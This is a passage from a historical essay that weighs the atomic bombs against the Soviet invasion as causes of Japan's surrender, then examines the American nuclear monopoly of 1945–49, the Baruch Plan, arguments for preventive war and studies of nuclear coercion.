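- 7 August: President Truman's announcement that this was an atomic bomb reaches Tokyo at about 1 a.m. The army wants to investigate before it believes him. In the afternoon the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, cables his ambassador in Moscow to press for an answer on mediation.
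- 8 August: At noon the ambassador's reply arrives: the Soviet foreign minister will see him that night. At 4.40 p.m. Togo meets Emperor Hirohito. At 11 p.m. the ambassador goes to his meeting in Moscow and receives a declaration of war.
- 9 August: Soviet troops invade Manchuria, and Tokyo hears of it at about 4 a.m. The Supreme War Council, the six men who directed the war, meets that morning. During the meeting it learns of a second bomb, a plutonium weapon of about 21 kilotons, on Nagasaki. Togo wants to accept the Potsdam terms if the emperor can stay. The army minister and the two chiefs of staff also want no occupation, and want Japan to disarm itself and run any war crimes trials.
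- 10 August: At a conference that began the night before, the emperor sides with Togo. Japan offers to surrender if the emperor keeps his powers as sovereign. The American reply places him under the commander of the occupation.
- 14 August: The emperor intervenes again and Japan accepts. That night, officers seize the palace, but their seniors do not support them and the coup fails.
- 15 August: Japan announces its surrender.

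Estimates of the death toll depend heavily on when one stops counting. Ord estimates that the Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 people immediately, 140,000 within five months and 200,000 within five years. He puts Nagasaki's toll at about 60 per cent of Hiroshima's. If that ratio holds over time, the two bombs killed about 110,000 people immediately and about 320,000 within five years.

### The bomb or the Soviet attack

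The historians Sadao Asada and Richard Frank think the bomb mattered more than the Soviet attack. Asada's best evidence comes from the two and a half days before that attack, when the bomb was the only new shock. He argues that Togo proposed accepting the Potsdam terms at a cabinet meeting on 7 August. On 8 August the emperor told Togo that the new weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war. That night the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, said he would give his views on ending the war at the next day's meeting. If Asada reads these events correctly, the leadership had changed its mind before the Soviet Union attacked.

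Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, disputes each point. Only one witness, the cabinet secretary Hisatsune Sakomizu, reported Togo's proposal, and Togo's memoirs do not mention it. Togo also cabled Moscow straight after the meeting, so he was evidently still pursuing mediation. The emperor spoke of bargaining for better conditions, and Japan was bargaining only with the Soviet government.

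Evidence published since then supports Hasegawa's reading of the emperor's words. The Japanese foreign ministry's history had dated the emperor's meeting with Togo to the morning of 8 August, but the official annals of Hirohito's reign, published in 2014, give the time as 4.40 p.m. Chijiwa points out that by then both men would have known that Moscow's answer might be only hours away. It would have been strange for them to give up on mediation at that moment.

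Suzuki's statement is harder to dismiss. In both of Sakomizu's memoirs, Suzuki asked for a discussion of ending the war after he learned that the weapon was atomic and before he knew of the Soviet invasion. Hasegawa notes that the two memoirs give different timings, and that Suzuki's biography says he finally made up his mind after the invasion. Even so, the bomb seems to have made the matter more urgent, even if Suzuki still hoped to end the war through Moscow.

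The timing of the council's meetings also supports Hasegawa. The council did not meet for three days after Hiroshima, but it met within hours of the news from Manchuria. Frank has a reasonable explanation for the delay. Japan's commanders knew from their own atomic programme how hard it was to make fissile material, so they doubted that the United States had many bombs. The navy's chief of staff also thought international opinion might stop the Americans from using more.

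On Frank's account, Nagasaki should have been a severe blow, because it showed that the Americans could repeat Hiroshima. That afternoon the army minister, Korechika Anami, told the cabinet that the Americans might have a hundred bombs and that Tokyo could be next. Yet he continued to oppose surrender on Togo's terms, and Hasegawa finds no sign that the news changed anyone's position. Anami's figure was far too high, as the Americans would not have had a third bomb ready until about 19 August.

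On 9 August, Chijiwa notes, Japan's military leaders went from rejecting the Potsdam terms outright to arguing over conditions. *The Winning Weapon?* (Wilson 2007) explains this by arguing that Japan's two plans, mediation and Ketsu Go (the defence of the homeland), could still have worked after Hiroshima but not after the Soviet attack. This is clearly true of mediation. It is less clear for Ketsu Go, because the army's chief of staff told the emperor on the night of 9 August that the plan still stood. Tokyo also had little idea how large the Soviet invasion was. According to Frank, commanders in Manchuria reported three Soviet infantry divisions when there were at least fifteen.

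Hasegawa replies that the political effect mattered more than the fighting in Manchuria. Chijiwa goes a little further, suggesting that Moscow's refusal to mediate was the critical event. If so, a firm refusal without an invasion might also have pushed Japan towards surrender. But the invasion gave Japan another reason to hurry. On 13 August Suzuki warned that if Japan delayed, the Soviet Union would take Hokkaido, the northernmost of the main islands, as well as Manchuria and Korea. He wanted to end the war while Japan could still deal with the United States.

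The emperor's public explanations do not settle the question. In his announcement to the nation, he mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb" but not the Soviet Union, and he did the reverse in his message to the armed forces two days later. He presumably chose the reason each audience would accept most easily. His adviser Koichi Kido later said that blaming defeat on science would help the military save face.

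On 12 August the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, privately called the bombs and the Soviet attack gifts from the gods, because they let the government stop the war without admitting that it feared unrest at home. Frank gives this fear considerable weight, and notes that the emperor repeatedly mentioned the domestic situation when he explained his decision.

On balance, the sequence of events supports Hasegawa's view that the Soviet attack forced Japan to surrender, but it does not show that the bombs were unnecessary. Hasegawa thinks the Soviet attack alone would almost certainly have ended the war before 1 November, the planned date of the American invasion, and that the two bombs alone probably would not have. He does not claim to know whether Japan could have held out against all seven bombs the Americans expected to make by then. Other historians think both the bombs and the Soviet attack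 were needed, which is plausible but equally hard to prove.

The bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet attack may also have been linked. Ord notes that Stalin declared war quickly after hearing about Hiroshima. But Stalin had already promised to attack. Truman wrote in his diary for 17 July, quoted in the Association for Asian Studies' *Learning from Truman's Decision*, that Stalin would be in the war on 15 August. The bomb may therefore have brought the Soviet attack forward by about a week.

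### Was Japan about to surrender anyway?

In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, concluded that Japan would have surrendered before 1 November 1945 even without the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack. Many later writers relied on this conclusion to argue that the bombs were unnecessary. The historian Barton Bernstein reexamined the survey's evidence and found that it did not support the conclusion. Hasegawa also plays down the bomb's role, but he agrees with Bernstein and says that the testimony the survey collected overwhelmingly shows that the bombs and the Soviet attack were decisive.

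The political scientist Robert Pape argues that Japan's leaders surrendered because they came to doubt that they could hold the home islands, and that they would probably have surrendered at about the same time without the atomic bomb. The naval blockade had cut off supplies from abroad. The fall of Okinawa in June had put the southern island of Kyushu within range of American tactical aircraft. Then the rapid collapse of Japan's armies in Manchuria suggested that the army at home would do no better. Pape does not think the threat of more atomic bombs added much, because ordinary bombing had already destroyed so much of urban Japan.

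Pape's argument explains Japan's weakness better than the timing of its surrender. The blockade had been cutting off the country's supplies for months, yet in June an imperial conference approved Ketsu Go, the plan to defend the home islands, despite warnings in staff papers that the food supply would collapse. When the emperor first intervened, Tokyo did not yet know how badly the fighting in Manchuria was going, so that news cannot explain his intervention.

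The defence of Kyushu was also getting stronger. American planners had expected to face six divisions there when they landed, but by August Japan had fourteen. It had about 10,700 aircraft, more than three times the American forecast, and intended many of them for suicide attacks. In late July General MacArthur's intelligence chief warned that the invaders might have no advantage in numbers. Casualties were Truman's main concern about the invasion, which Frank thinks was in serious doubt by the time Japan surrendered.

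Even without an invasion, a longer war could have been terrible for Japan. The average diet had fallen from about 2,000 calories a day in 1941 to 1,640 in 1945, and about half the population lived in areas that could not feed themselves. On 11 August the American air force ordered its bombers to put railways ahead of cities. With coastal shipping almost at a standstill, the railways were the main way left to move food in bulk. The survey estimated that about two days of attacks could have cut the most important lines. Japan might well have surrendered later without the atomic bombs, but many more people might have starved first.

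### Why the Americans used it

Whether the bomb ended the war is a separate question from why the Americans dropped it. E-International Relations' *Strategic or Symbolic?* summarises the historian Gar Alperovitz's 1965 argument that American leaders dropped it mainly to intimidate the Soviet Union and gain diplomatic leverage. Even if he is right, the bomb could still have caused Japan's surrender. It is also possible that the Soviet attack persuaded Japan to surrender, even if American leaders dropped the bomb only to save lives.

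Chijiwa finds no conclusive evidence that intimidating Moscow was a purpose of the bombings, and says that historians increasingly reject the theory. Truman's letters show that he still wanted the Soviet Union to join the war after the first successful bomb test.

Hasegawa defends a narrower claim, that Truman was racing to end the war before Stalin could join it. In an exchange of letters, *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, he answers Asada's objection that two weeks was too short for such a race. The American reply to Japan's surrender offer of 10 August is harder to reconcile with his claim. Soviet troops were already advancing, and a government in a hurry could have accepted Japan's one condition, that the emperor keep his position. Instead, the Americans refused to guarantee this and asked Moscow to approve their reply, which gave Stalin a chance to delay.

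Chijiwa concludes that the Americans mainly wanted to end the war early and limit their losses, but took too little care over how they did it. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the army's chief of staff approved the bombing orders on 25 July. Truman issued no order of his own, and Groves later described the president's part as a decision to let existing plans go ahead.

In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Wellerstein raises further doubts about how much Truman decided. He questions the familiar story that Truman had to choose between bombing Japan and invading it, and argues that Truman thought the first target was purely military. According to Publishers Weekly's review, part of his evidence is that Stimson's notes of their meetings never mention telling Truman that civilians would die. A gap in someone's notes is weak evidence, but the argument fits Truman's later belief, reported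 by New Books Network, that nobody should use the bomb again. If Wellerstein is right, Truman, who alone had the authority to use the bomb, did not fully understand what it was about to do.

### One bomb or hundreds of tons of incendiaries

The atomic bombs were not clearly deadlier than the worst conventional raid. On the night of 9 to 10 March 1945, American bombers burned sixteen square miles of Tokyo and killed between 90,000 and 100,000 people. The US Army Heritage and Education Center calls the raid the deadliest air attack of the war. The raid probably killed more people immediately than the Hiroshima bomb did, although Hiroshima's eventual toll may have been higher. Ord estimates that conventional bombing killed about 400,000 civilians in Japan.

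By a rough estimate of cost per death, the first atomic bombs only just matched firebombing, a method that the air force already had. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano takes a figure of about £5,000 per death for firebombing, which he tentatively converts to $10,000. He assumes that each atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people. Dividing the Manhattan Project's cost of nearly $2 billion by 200,000 deaths from the two bombs also gives a little under $10,000.

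The comparison is rough, and Christiano says the numbers could be badly wrong. The pound was worth four dollars during the war, so if his source used wartime pounds, firebombing cost $20,000 per death and the atomic bombs cost about half that. If one counts only immediate deaths, the atomic bombs cost about $17,000 per death. Either way, the two methods' costs per death are within about a factor of two of each other.

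Christiano uses an estimate of $25 million for each additional bomb, excluding development. That is $250 per death, a small fraction of the cost of firebombing. By 1950 the United States had more than a hundred bombs over which to spread the development cost. Even with that cost included, he reckons that they then cost about a tenth as much per death as firebombing. This assumes that the bombers get through and that every target is as crowded as Hiroshima.

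How abrupt the advantage was depends on what one measures. Plutonium releases about three million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, far more than any earlier explosive. There was no such jump in explosive power per dollar. Ord thinks that even without the development costs, another Nagasaki-type bomb probably cost more than the same explosive power in TNT. One reader of Christiano's post suggested measuring the time needed to destroy each target. By that measure the change was dramatic, because one aircraft could now do in one flight what had taken a large force of bombers. But after Nagasaki the Americans had to wait for their next bomb, while their conventional bombers could keep flying. The new weapon became a large military advantage only as the factories produced more bombs.

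Japan was also about the easiest opponent to use the bomb against. It was blockaded and hungry, its air defences were weak, and it had no atomic bomb or long-range bombers to strike back at American cities. Even so, Japan's leaders spent the first three days after Hiroshima waiting to hear from Moscow, and it took the Soviet Union's entry into the war and two interventions by the emperor before they accepted the American terms.

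## Four years of American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The four years after the war were the United States' best chance to use its monopoly on the bomb to make a strong rival give way. Unlike Japan, which was hungry and losing when the first atomic bomb fell on it, the Soviet Union had just won its war, and its army occupied the eastern half of Europe. Truman's government wanted Moscow to allow more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, withdraw from Iran, open the roads to Berlin, and accept international control of atomic plants. The Soviet Union did leave Iran and reopen the roads to Berlin, but it is doubtful that the bomb was the main reason in either case.

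### A monopoly on very few bombs

For most of this time the United States had hardly any atomic bombs. In 1982 the historian David Alan Rosenberg published figures for the early stockpile, and the government later released the totals for 1949 onwards. The numbers in the table come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. A megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT.

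| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Built that year | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 |

The American monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The United States probably had between 50 and 170 bombs by then.

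Production nearly stopped after the war. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes Groves struggling in 1946 to hold together the parts of the Manhattan Project that made uranium-235 and plutonium. Technical problems threatened to close a reactor at Hanford, which supplied the plutonium and the polonium for the initiators, the devices that start the chain reaction. Polonium loses half its strength in 138 days, so even finished bombs needed a steady supply of new initiators. In the spring of 1947 the country probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. When Truman learned how little there was, one person in the room thought he "looked grim and gray".

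The bombs were also awkward to use. In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), Rosenberg writes that each one weighed about 10,000 pounds and took 39 men more than two days to assemble. The ground crew then had to lower it into a pit, roll the aircraft over it and hoist the bomb into place. The armed forces had too few trained assembly teams even for the existing bombs. They also didn't have custody of the bombs, because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission controlled both the weapons and their assembly.

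Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the atomic bomb. The air force had 46 of them at the end of the war, and only 23 still worked at the end of 1946. Battle gives 22 for 1947, when demobilisation had left the Strategic Air Command, which would have flown any atomic attack, with half its manpower. Rosenberg counts about thirty in 1948, all in one unit in New Mexico. The bombers could not fly from the United States to most Soviet cities and back, so they needed bases in Britain or elsewhere overseas. General Curtis LeMay took over the command in October 1948. A few months later he ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and by his own account no aircraft completed the mission as planned.

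Bomb design and production improved quickly in the last year and a half of the monopoly. In the spring of 1948 the Americans tested a levitated core, which leaves a gap between the ball of fissile material and the heavy shell around it. The explosives drive the shell across the gap, so it hits the ball harder than it would if the two started in contact. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, puts the increase in yield at 75 per cent for the same amount of material. The first mass-produced bomb, the Mark IV, went into production in March 1949.

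Very few people knew any of these numbers. In a 1949 speech recovered by FAS's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that gave civilians control of the bomb, complained that only the atomic commissioners, senior officers and a few others could tell whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Even in the 1980s, Norris and his co-authors estimated that there had been 700 warheads in 1950, more than twice the true number. The secrecy presumably helped the United States look stronger than it was. It also meant that most of the officials who might have wanted to exploit the monopoly did not know how many bombs the country had.

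### What a war plan would have achieved

In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked Groves for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, when there was material for one or two. By 1947 the military estimated that it would take about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. War plans continued to require more bombs than the stockpile held, though the gap had narrowed by 1949.

TROJAN, the plan in force early that year, called for a response to Soviet aggression that would open with atomic attacks on 70 urban areas in about thirty days. Rosenberg puts the number of bombs at 133, or just under two for each area. The 1948 stockpile held about 38 per cent of that number. To deliver all 133, each of the thirty or so modified bombers of 1948 would have had to fly more than four missions in a month, with no losses. By the end of 1949 the United States had 37 more bombs than the plan required, but its monopoly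 was already over.

The defence secretary had asked in October 1948 what such an attack would accomplish. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon. For *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) were told to assume that every bomb would reach its target. This was generous, and the Joint Chiefs were studying the chances of delivery separately.

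Even so, the committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40 per cent, and not permanently. It might kill as many as 2.7 million people and harm another 4 million, in cities with a combined population of 28 million. The Soviet Union had just lost around 27 million people in the war with Germany, ten times the committee's highest estimate of deaths, and had fought on to Berlin. The committee did not think the bombing would bring surrender or critically weaken the leadership's hold on the country. It expected most Soviet people to resent the United States more and fight harder.

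The attack would also take time to weaken Soviet forces. It would do the most damage to oil refining, but the Soviet army, navy and air force would start the war with fuel in their tanks and depots, so shortages would slow them only later. The committee thought that Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. American and British intelligence considered it possible that they would overrun Western Europe, Scandinavia and most of Turkey within about ninety days. The United States could have destroyed many Soviet cities and still have had to liberate Western Europe again.

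The officers still called the bomb the only way to inflict rapid and serious damage on the Soviet capacity for war. They considered its early use a very great advantage and recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible. They thought bombing would help other forces to win, and that without those forces the opportunity would pass. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, but pointed out that the oil industry would suffer much more than the average, and that the predictions about Soviet morale were "informed opinions" on a subject nobody could evaluate firmly.

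The estimate could have been wrong in either direction, since Soviet morale might have cracked or half the bombers might never have arrived. But it was the best the American military had. If it was right, the United States could not have forced the Soviet Union to surrender by bombing alone in early 1949, and its atomic monopoly fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

### London, Iran and Berlin

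The first diplomatic test came in September 1945, five weeks after Hiroshima, when the foreign ministers of the victorious powers met in London to write peace treaties with Italy, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Finland. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, wanted Moscow to broaden the governments it had installed in Romania and Bulgaria. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Byrnes looked forward to having the bomb in his pocket as a great help in the negotiations.

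Byrnes made no serious threat. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, raised the subject first by asking whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes joked that if Molotov didn't stop stalling, he would pull one out and use it. Molotov conceded nothing, and the conference ended in October without a joint statement. In December Byrnes went to Moscow, where he settled for token changes to the two governments and promised American recognition in return.

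The historian David Holloway explains this stubbornness in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Stalin did not expect the United States to start a war soon, but he did expect it to use the bomb for political pressure, and he thought any sign of fear would invite more. Soviet diplomats therefore became harder to deal with. In September 1946 Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were "meant to frighten those with weak nerves" and could not decide a war. He had reason to say this whether or not he believed it, and he was spending heavily on his own bomb. Still, three years later the American officers on Harmon's committee reached a fairly similar conclusion about whether atomic bombs could decide a war.

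Holloway thinks the bomb probably made Stalin more careful about using force, because a war with the United States would be so dangerous, but also made him less willing to compromise, because a concession might look like weakness. If he is right, the monopoly helped Washington deter a Soviet attack but may have made it harder to get concessions from Moscow.

People most often cite Iran as a success for atomic threats. The Soviet Union and Britain had occupied the country in 1941 and agreed to leave within six months of the end of the war. The deadline passed on 2 March 1946 with Soviet troops still in the north, where they were protecting two separatist governments. Washington sent a protest and backed Iran's complaint to the United Nations Security Council. Late that month Moscow announced a withdrawal, and the troops had gone by May.

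Historians have searched without success for the ultimatum Truman later said he had sent Stalin, and in 1952 the White House explained that he had not meant the word in its technical sense. A simpler explanation for the Soviet withdrawal from Iran is that in early April the Iranian prime minister agreed to a joint oil company that would have given Moscow much of what it had been asking for. The Iranian parliament rejected the agreement the following year, after the Soviet army had left. Stalin may well have weighed the risk of a quarrel with a country that had atomic bombs, but publicity and the promise of oil seem sufficient to explain his decision.

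The Berlin blockade was the most dangerous of the three crises. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals connecting West Berlin to the western zones of Germany. Stalin wanted to stop the Western powers from creating a separate West German state, or else to push them out of West Berlin. The United States wanted to stay there and continue its plans for West Germany.

In July 1948 the United States sent about sixty B-29s to Britain, but Truman was not preparing to use them for an atomic attack. The press took them for atomic bombers, though none had been modified to carry the bomb. That month Truman also turned down a request to put the atomic stockpile in military hands. According to the diary of David Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, Truman told his advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed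 people.

An airlift of more than two million tons of food, coal and other supplies kept West Berlin alive. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 and got little more than a meeting of foreign ministers in return. The Western powers kept their half of the city, and West Germany came into existence that month.

The bomb may have helped the airlift by discouraging Soviet forces from shooting down the transport aircraft, which they harassed. But Stalin began the blockade in the third year of the American monopoly, when the United States had fifty bombs. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, classify the American signals over Berlin as deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from acting. Most researchers agree that compellence, a threat meant to make someone act, is harder. Compellence is also closer to what people mean when they say a lead in AI would let its holder dictate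 terms.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly. Early that year a group of officials and scientists led by Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous atomic plant. Countries could do only safe atomic work on their own. If a state seized a mine or a plant, the others would have plenty of warning and could start building bombs too.

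Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working. Baruch introduced the plan on 14 June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) calls the plan revolutionary.

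The main problem was the order of the steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would first have opened its territory to inspectors, handed over its uranium and stopped its own programme while the United States kept its bombs. If Washington then changed its mind, Moscow would have lost years of work and revealed the location of its mines and factories. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones first, then settling the details of control. The Americans would have had to scrap their bombs in return for a Soviet promise they had no way to check.

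Even if both sides had fully carried out the American plan, the United States would have kept an advantage. It would still have had thousands of people who had designed bombs and run the factories, so it could have rebuilt faster than anyone else if the system had collapsed. The authority would also have decided by majority vote, at a time when most members of the United Nations sided with Washington. As Moscow saw it, the American monopoly would probably end anyway, and the plan would have replaced it with an American lead protected by treaty.

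This seems to be roughly how Soviet leaders saw it. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's literature review, conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers 1944 to 1951 and finds several causes of the plan's failure. Cold War tension was growing, governments guarded their sovereignty, secrecy made it hard to discuss the subject properly even in private, and politicians in Washington had domestic opponents to satisfy.

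Zaidi and Dafoe describe the episode as a rare moment when influential people in the strongest country seriously considered giving up its most powerful weapon. But some of the support for the plan was shallow, and some officials backed it partly because they expected Moscow to refuse. In December 1946 the United Nations commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

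Holloway doubts that different terms would have worked, because Stalin had already decided that he needed a bomb. His view is plausible, but turning a temporary lead into a lasting settlement by agreement is difficult in any case, because the leader has the most to offer while its advantage is large, which is also when its rivals have the most reason to suspect the terms.

### Why there was no preventive war

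Some people thought the United States should attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, while only the Americans had the bomb. In early 1946 Groves wrote that a truly realistic country would let only firm allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy any other power's capacity to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to press Moscow to accept international control, by threatening war if necessary. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, told the American ambassador that the West should order the Soviet army out of Berlin and eastern Germany and raze Soviet cities if it refused.

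In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that such ideas were much more common in American government and journalism than people later remembered. Their proponents reasoned that the American advantage, the "wasting asset" of the title, would shrink as soon as the Soviet Union had bombs, so if war was likely anyway, it was better to fight early. Trachtenberg also shows that the argument became more pressing after the Soviet test ended the monopoly.

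Truman's government never adopted a policy of preventive war, partly for moral and political reasons. In a radio address in September 1950, Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators, not of free countries. That month the air force suspended the head of its Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet atomic bases in a week. Earlier that year, NSC-68, a government document, had argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender.

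Even a government without scruples would have had strong military reasons not to attack. If 133 bombs would not defeat the Soviet Union, the 13 that the United States had in 1947 would not either. A raid on the Soviet atomic programme alone would have needed fewer bombs, but American intelligence did not know where most of the important plants were. And the Soviet army could have responded to either attack by moving into Western Europe, which the United States was trying to protect.

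An ultimatum might have been less destructive than a war, and secrecy about the stockpile would have strengthened it, because Moscow could not be certain that the United States had only a dozen or so bombs. But Washington would have had to decide what to do if Stalin refused, and the few people who knew the size of the stockpile understood how weak the response would be. Enforcing a ban on Soviet bombs would also have required inspectors all over an enormous country, and probably an army to protect them.

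George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) nevertheless treats American restraint as a puzzle, because the threat did not have to be perfect and the potential gain, a world in which no hostile state had nuclear weapons, was very large. The government may have held back partly because it did not know how much time it had. Many officials expected the monopoly to last well into the 1950s, so waiting looked safe. An ultimatum needed both a large enough stockpile and an opponent without the bomb. Those conditions overlapped for a few months in 1949 at most, and nobody could have identified those months at the time.

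### Do nuclear threats work in general?

Three crises and one failed treaty are a small sample, and political scientists have looked for patterns in larger ones. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's (2017) book on nuclear coercion, analyses 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 on which one or more states demanded a change from another and threatened force. Counting each challenger and target separately gives 242 pairs, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49. The chapter counts a threat as successful only if the target meets every demand and the challenger doesn't have to use force. The threat against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War therefore counts as a failure, because Iraq didn't leave Kuwait until the war drove it out.

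Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for challengers without them. Those with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded only 16 per cent of the time. In a statistical model that controls for the stakes, conventional military strength and other factors, nuclear states are still less likely to succeed, at 29 per cent against 41, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The result is the same when the measure is the number of bombs or the relative size of the two sides' arsenals.

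Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that coercers usually want things a nuclear weapon can destroy but cannot seize, such as territory or hostages. The coercer could instead threaten the target's cities, but the target can reasonably assume that the threat is empty, because using the weapon would bring an enormous international backlash and the coercer has usually been living without the thing it is demanding. A threat to use the bomb in self-defence is much easier to believe.

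Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reaches the opposite conclusion after studying 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. Kroenig argues that the state with more nuclear weapons tends to prevail because it would lose less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later chapter based on 52 pairings of states in such crises, finds that states with more nuclear weapons were more than ten times as likely as those with fewer to achieve their basic goals.

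In a reply to Kroenig, Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that the superior side won only 10 of the 20 crises, which they compare to a coin flip. The comparison is not quite fair, because their own table shows that eight of the other ten crises had no winner. The inferior side won alone only twice, over the Berlin Wall in 1961 and in Angola in 1975. Their stronger objection is that several of the superior side's victories had little to do with coercion. In 1964, for example, Belgian troops in American aircraft rescued hostages in the Congo. The database lists this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow.

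Kroenig also reasonably criticises the other side's data. Almost nothing in it, including the balance of conventional forces, predicts whether a threat will succeed, and some versions of the analysis suggest that weak states coerce better than strong ones. This could happen if weak states make threats only when they are confident of winning. Strong states may also demand more. If a strong state demands 90 per cent of a disputed province, a weak one demands 30 per cent, and each gets its way half the time, their success rates are identical but the strong state gains three times as much.

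Sechser and Fuhrmann checked part of this problem, whether nuclear states simply picked the hardest fights. They found that these states did not, since 51 per cent of their demands were over territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent for non-nuclear states. But this measure is crude and can't show how much each state asked for. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed Kroenig's data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that an arsenal's ability to survive an attack mattered more than its size. They also warned that the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

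We can learn little about the American monopoly from either study. Kroenig's crises all date from 1950 or later, because he studied only those in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failed threats by nuclear states includes no American threat before 1964, and their data exclude threats between countries already at war, including those the United States made against Japan in 1945. In an older and more relevant study, Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that a nuclear monopoly did help states prevail in crises, but by Downes and Glaser's count, only about 6 per cent of the cases in that study contained a nuclear threat meant to compel.

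Downes and Glaser therefore looked only for demands that a state backed with a nuclear threat. They found ten since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded. The United States made the first of the ten, against Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union made the second, during the Suez crisis of 1956. By this count, the United States never tried to compel the Soviet Union with the bomb during its monopoly. The years from 1945 to 1949 are therefore better evidence that a nuclear monopoly is hard to use than that nuclear threats fail.

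Their theory also suggests why Japan was different. Japan had chosen to fight without knowing about the bomb, so the bomb came as a shock that changed the balance in the middle of the war. After Hiroshima, Stalin could take the American bomb into account before he entered a confrontation, avoid those he was not prepared to see through, and hold firm in the rest. On this account, a new weapon loses some of its coercive power once it is no longer a surprise and rivals can plan around it. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, argue that different nuclear crises work in different ways, so it is not surprising that statistical results depend on which ones a researcher includes.

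### What the monopoly may have done quietly

A weaker state might make concessions to a nuclear-armed one before any threat or crisis, so researchers who count crises would miss them. Downes and Glaser think this has probably not happened, because concessions large enough to matter would be visible and they know of none. A weaker state also has good reason to wait and see whether a threat ever comes. Soviet behavior in these years fits their view, since the Soviet Union consolidated its control of Eastern Europe during the American monopoly, most openly with the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

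The stronger argument that the monopoly had a quiet effect concerns Western Europe. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, while the Soviet Union kept much larger ground forces near the middle of Germany. The United States could not have stopped those forces on the ground. It still encouraged the creation of a West German state, which Moscow strongly opposed, and in April 1949 it signed the North Atlantic Treaty, promising to treat an attack on its European allies as an attack on itself. Without the bomb, the United States would have had to back that promise with a large army in Europe or trust that the Soviet Union would not attack.

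The bomb probably gave American leaders the confidence to take these risks, and gave West Europeans some reason to believe them. It is much harder to show that it prevented an invasion. Stalin had a ruined country to rebuild, and there is no good evidence that he planned to march west, so there may have been no attack to deter. But he avoided shooting at the aircraft that were defeating his blockade of Berlin, which suggests that he did not want to risk a war.

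The promise to defend Europe was a considerable gain, and may be the monopoly's most important result. It helped the United States protect countries that wanted protection, but gave it no control over the Soviet Union. The monopoly ended less than five months after the North Atlantic Treaty was signed, so for most of its history the American guarantee has depended on having more or better bombs than an opponent who could strike back.

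## How the Soviet Union ended the monopoly

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Soviet spies had supplied the design, and the bomb was close to a copy of the one the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki, but this theft explains less about the end of the monopoly than people often suggest. Even with the stolen design, the Soviet crash programme took 48 months, compared with 34 for the American one. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, reactors and factories, and its spies could do little to relieve those shortages.

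### A small project until Hiroshima

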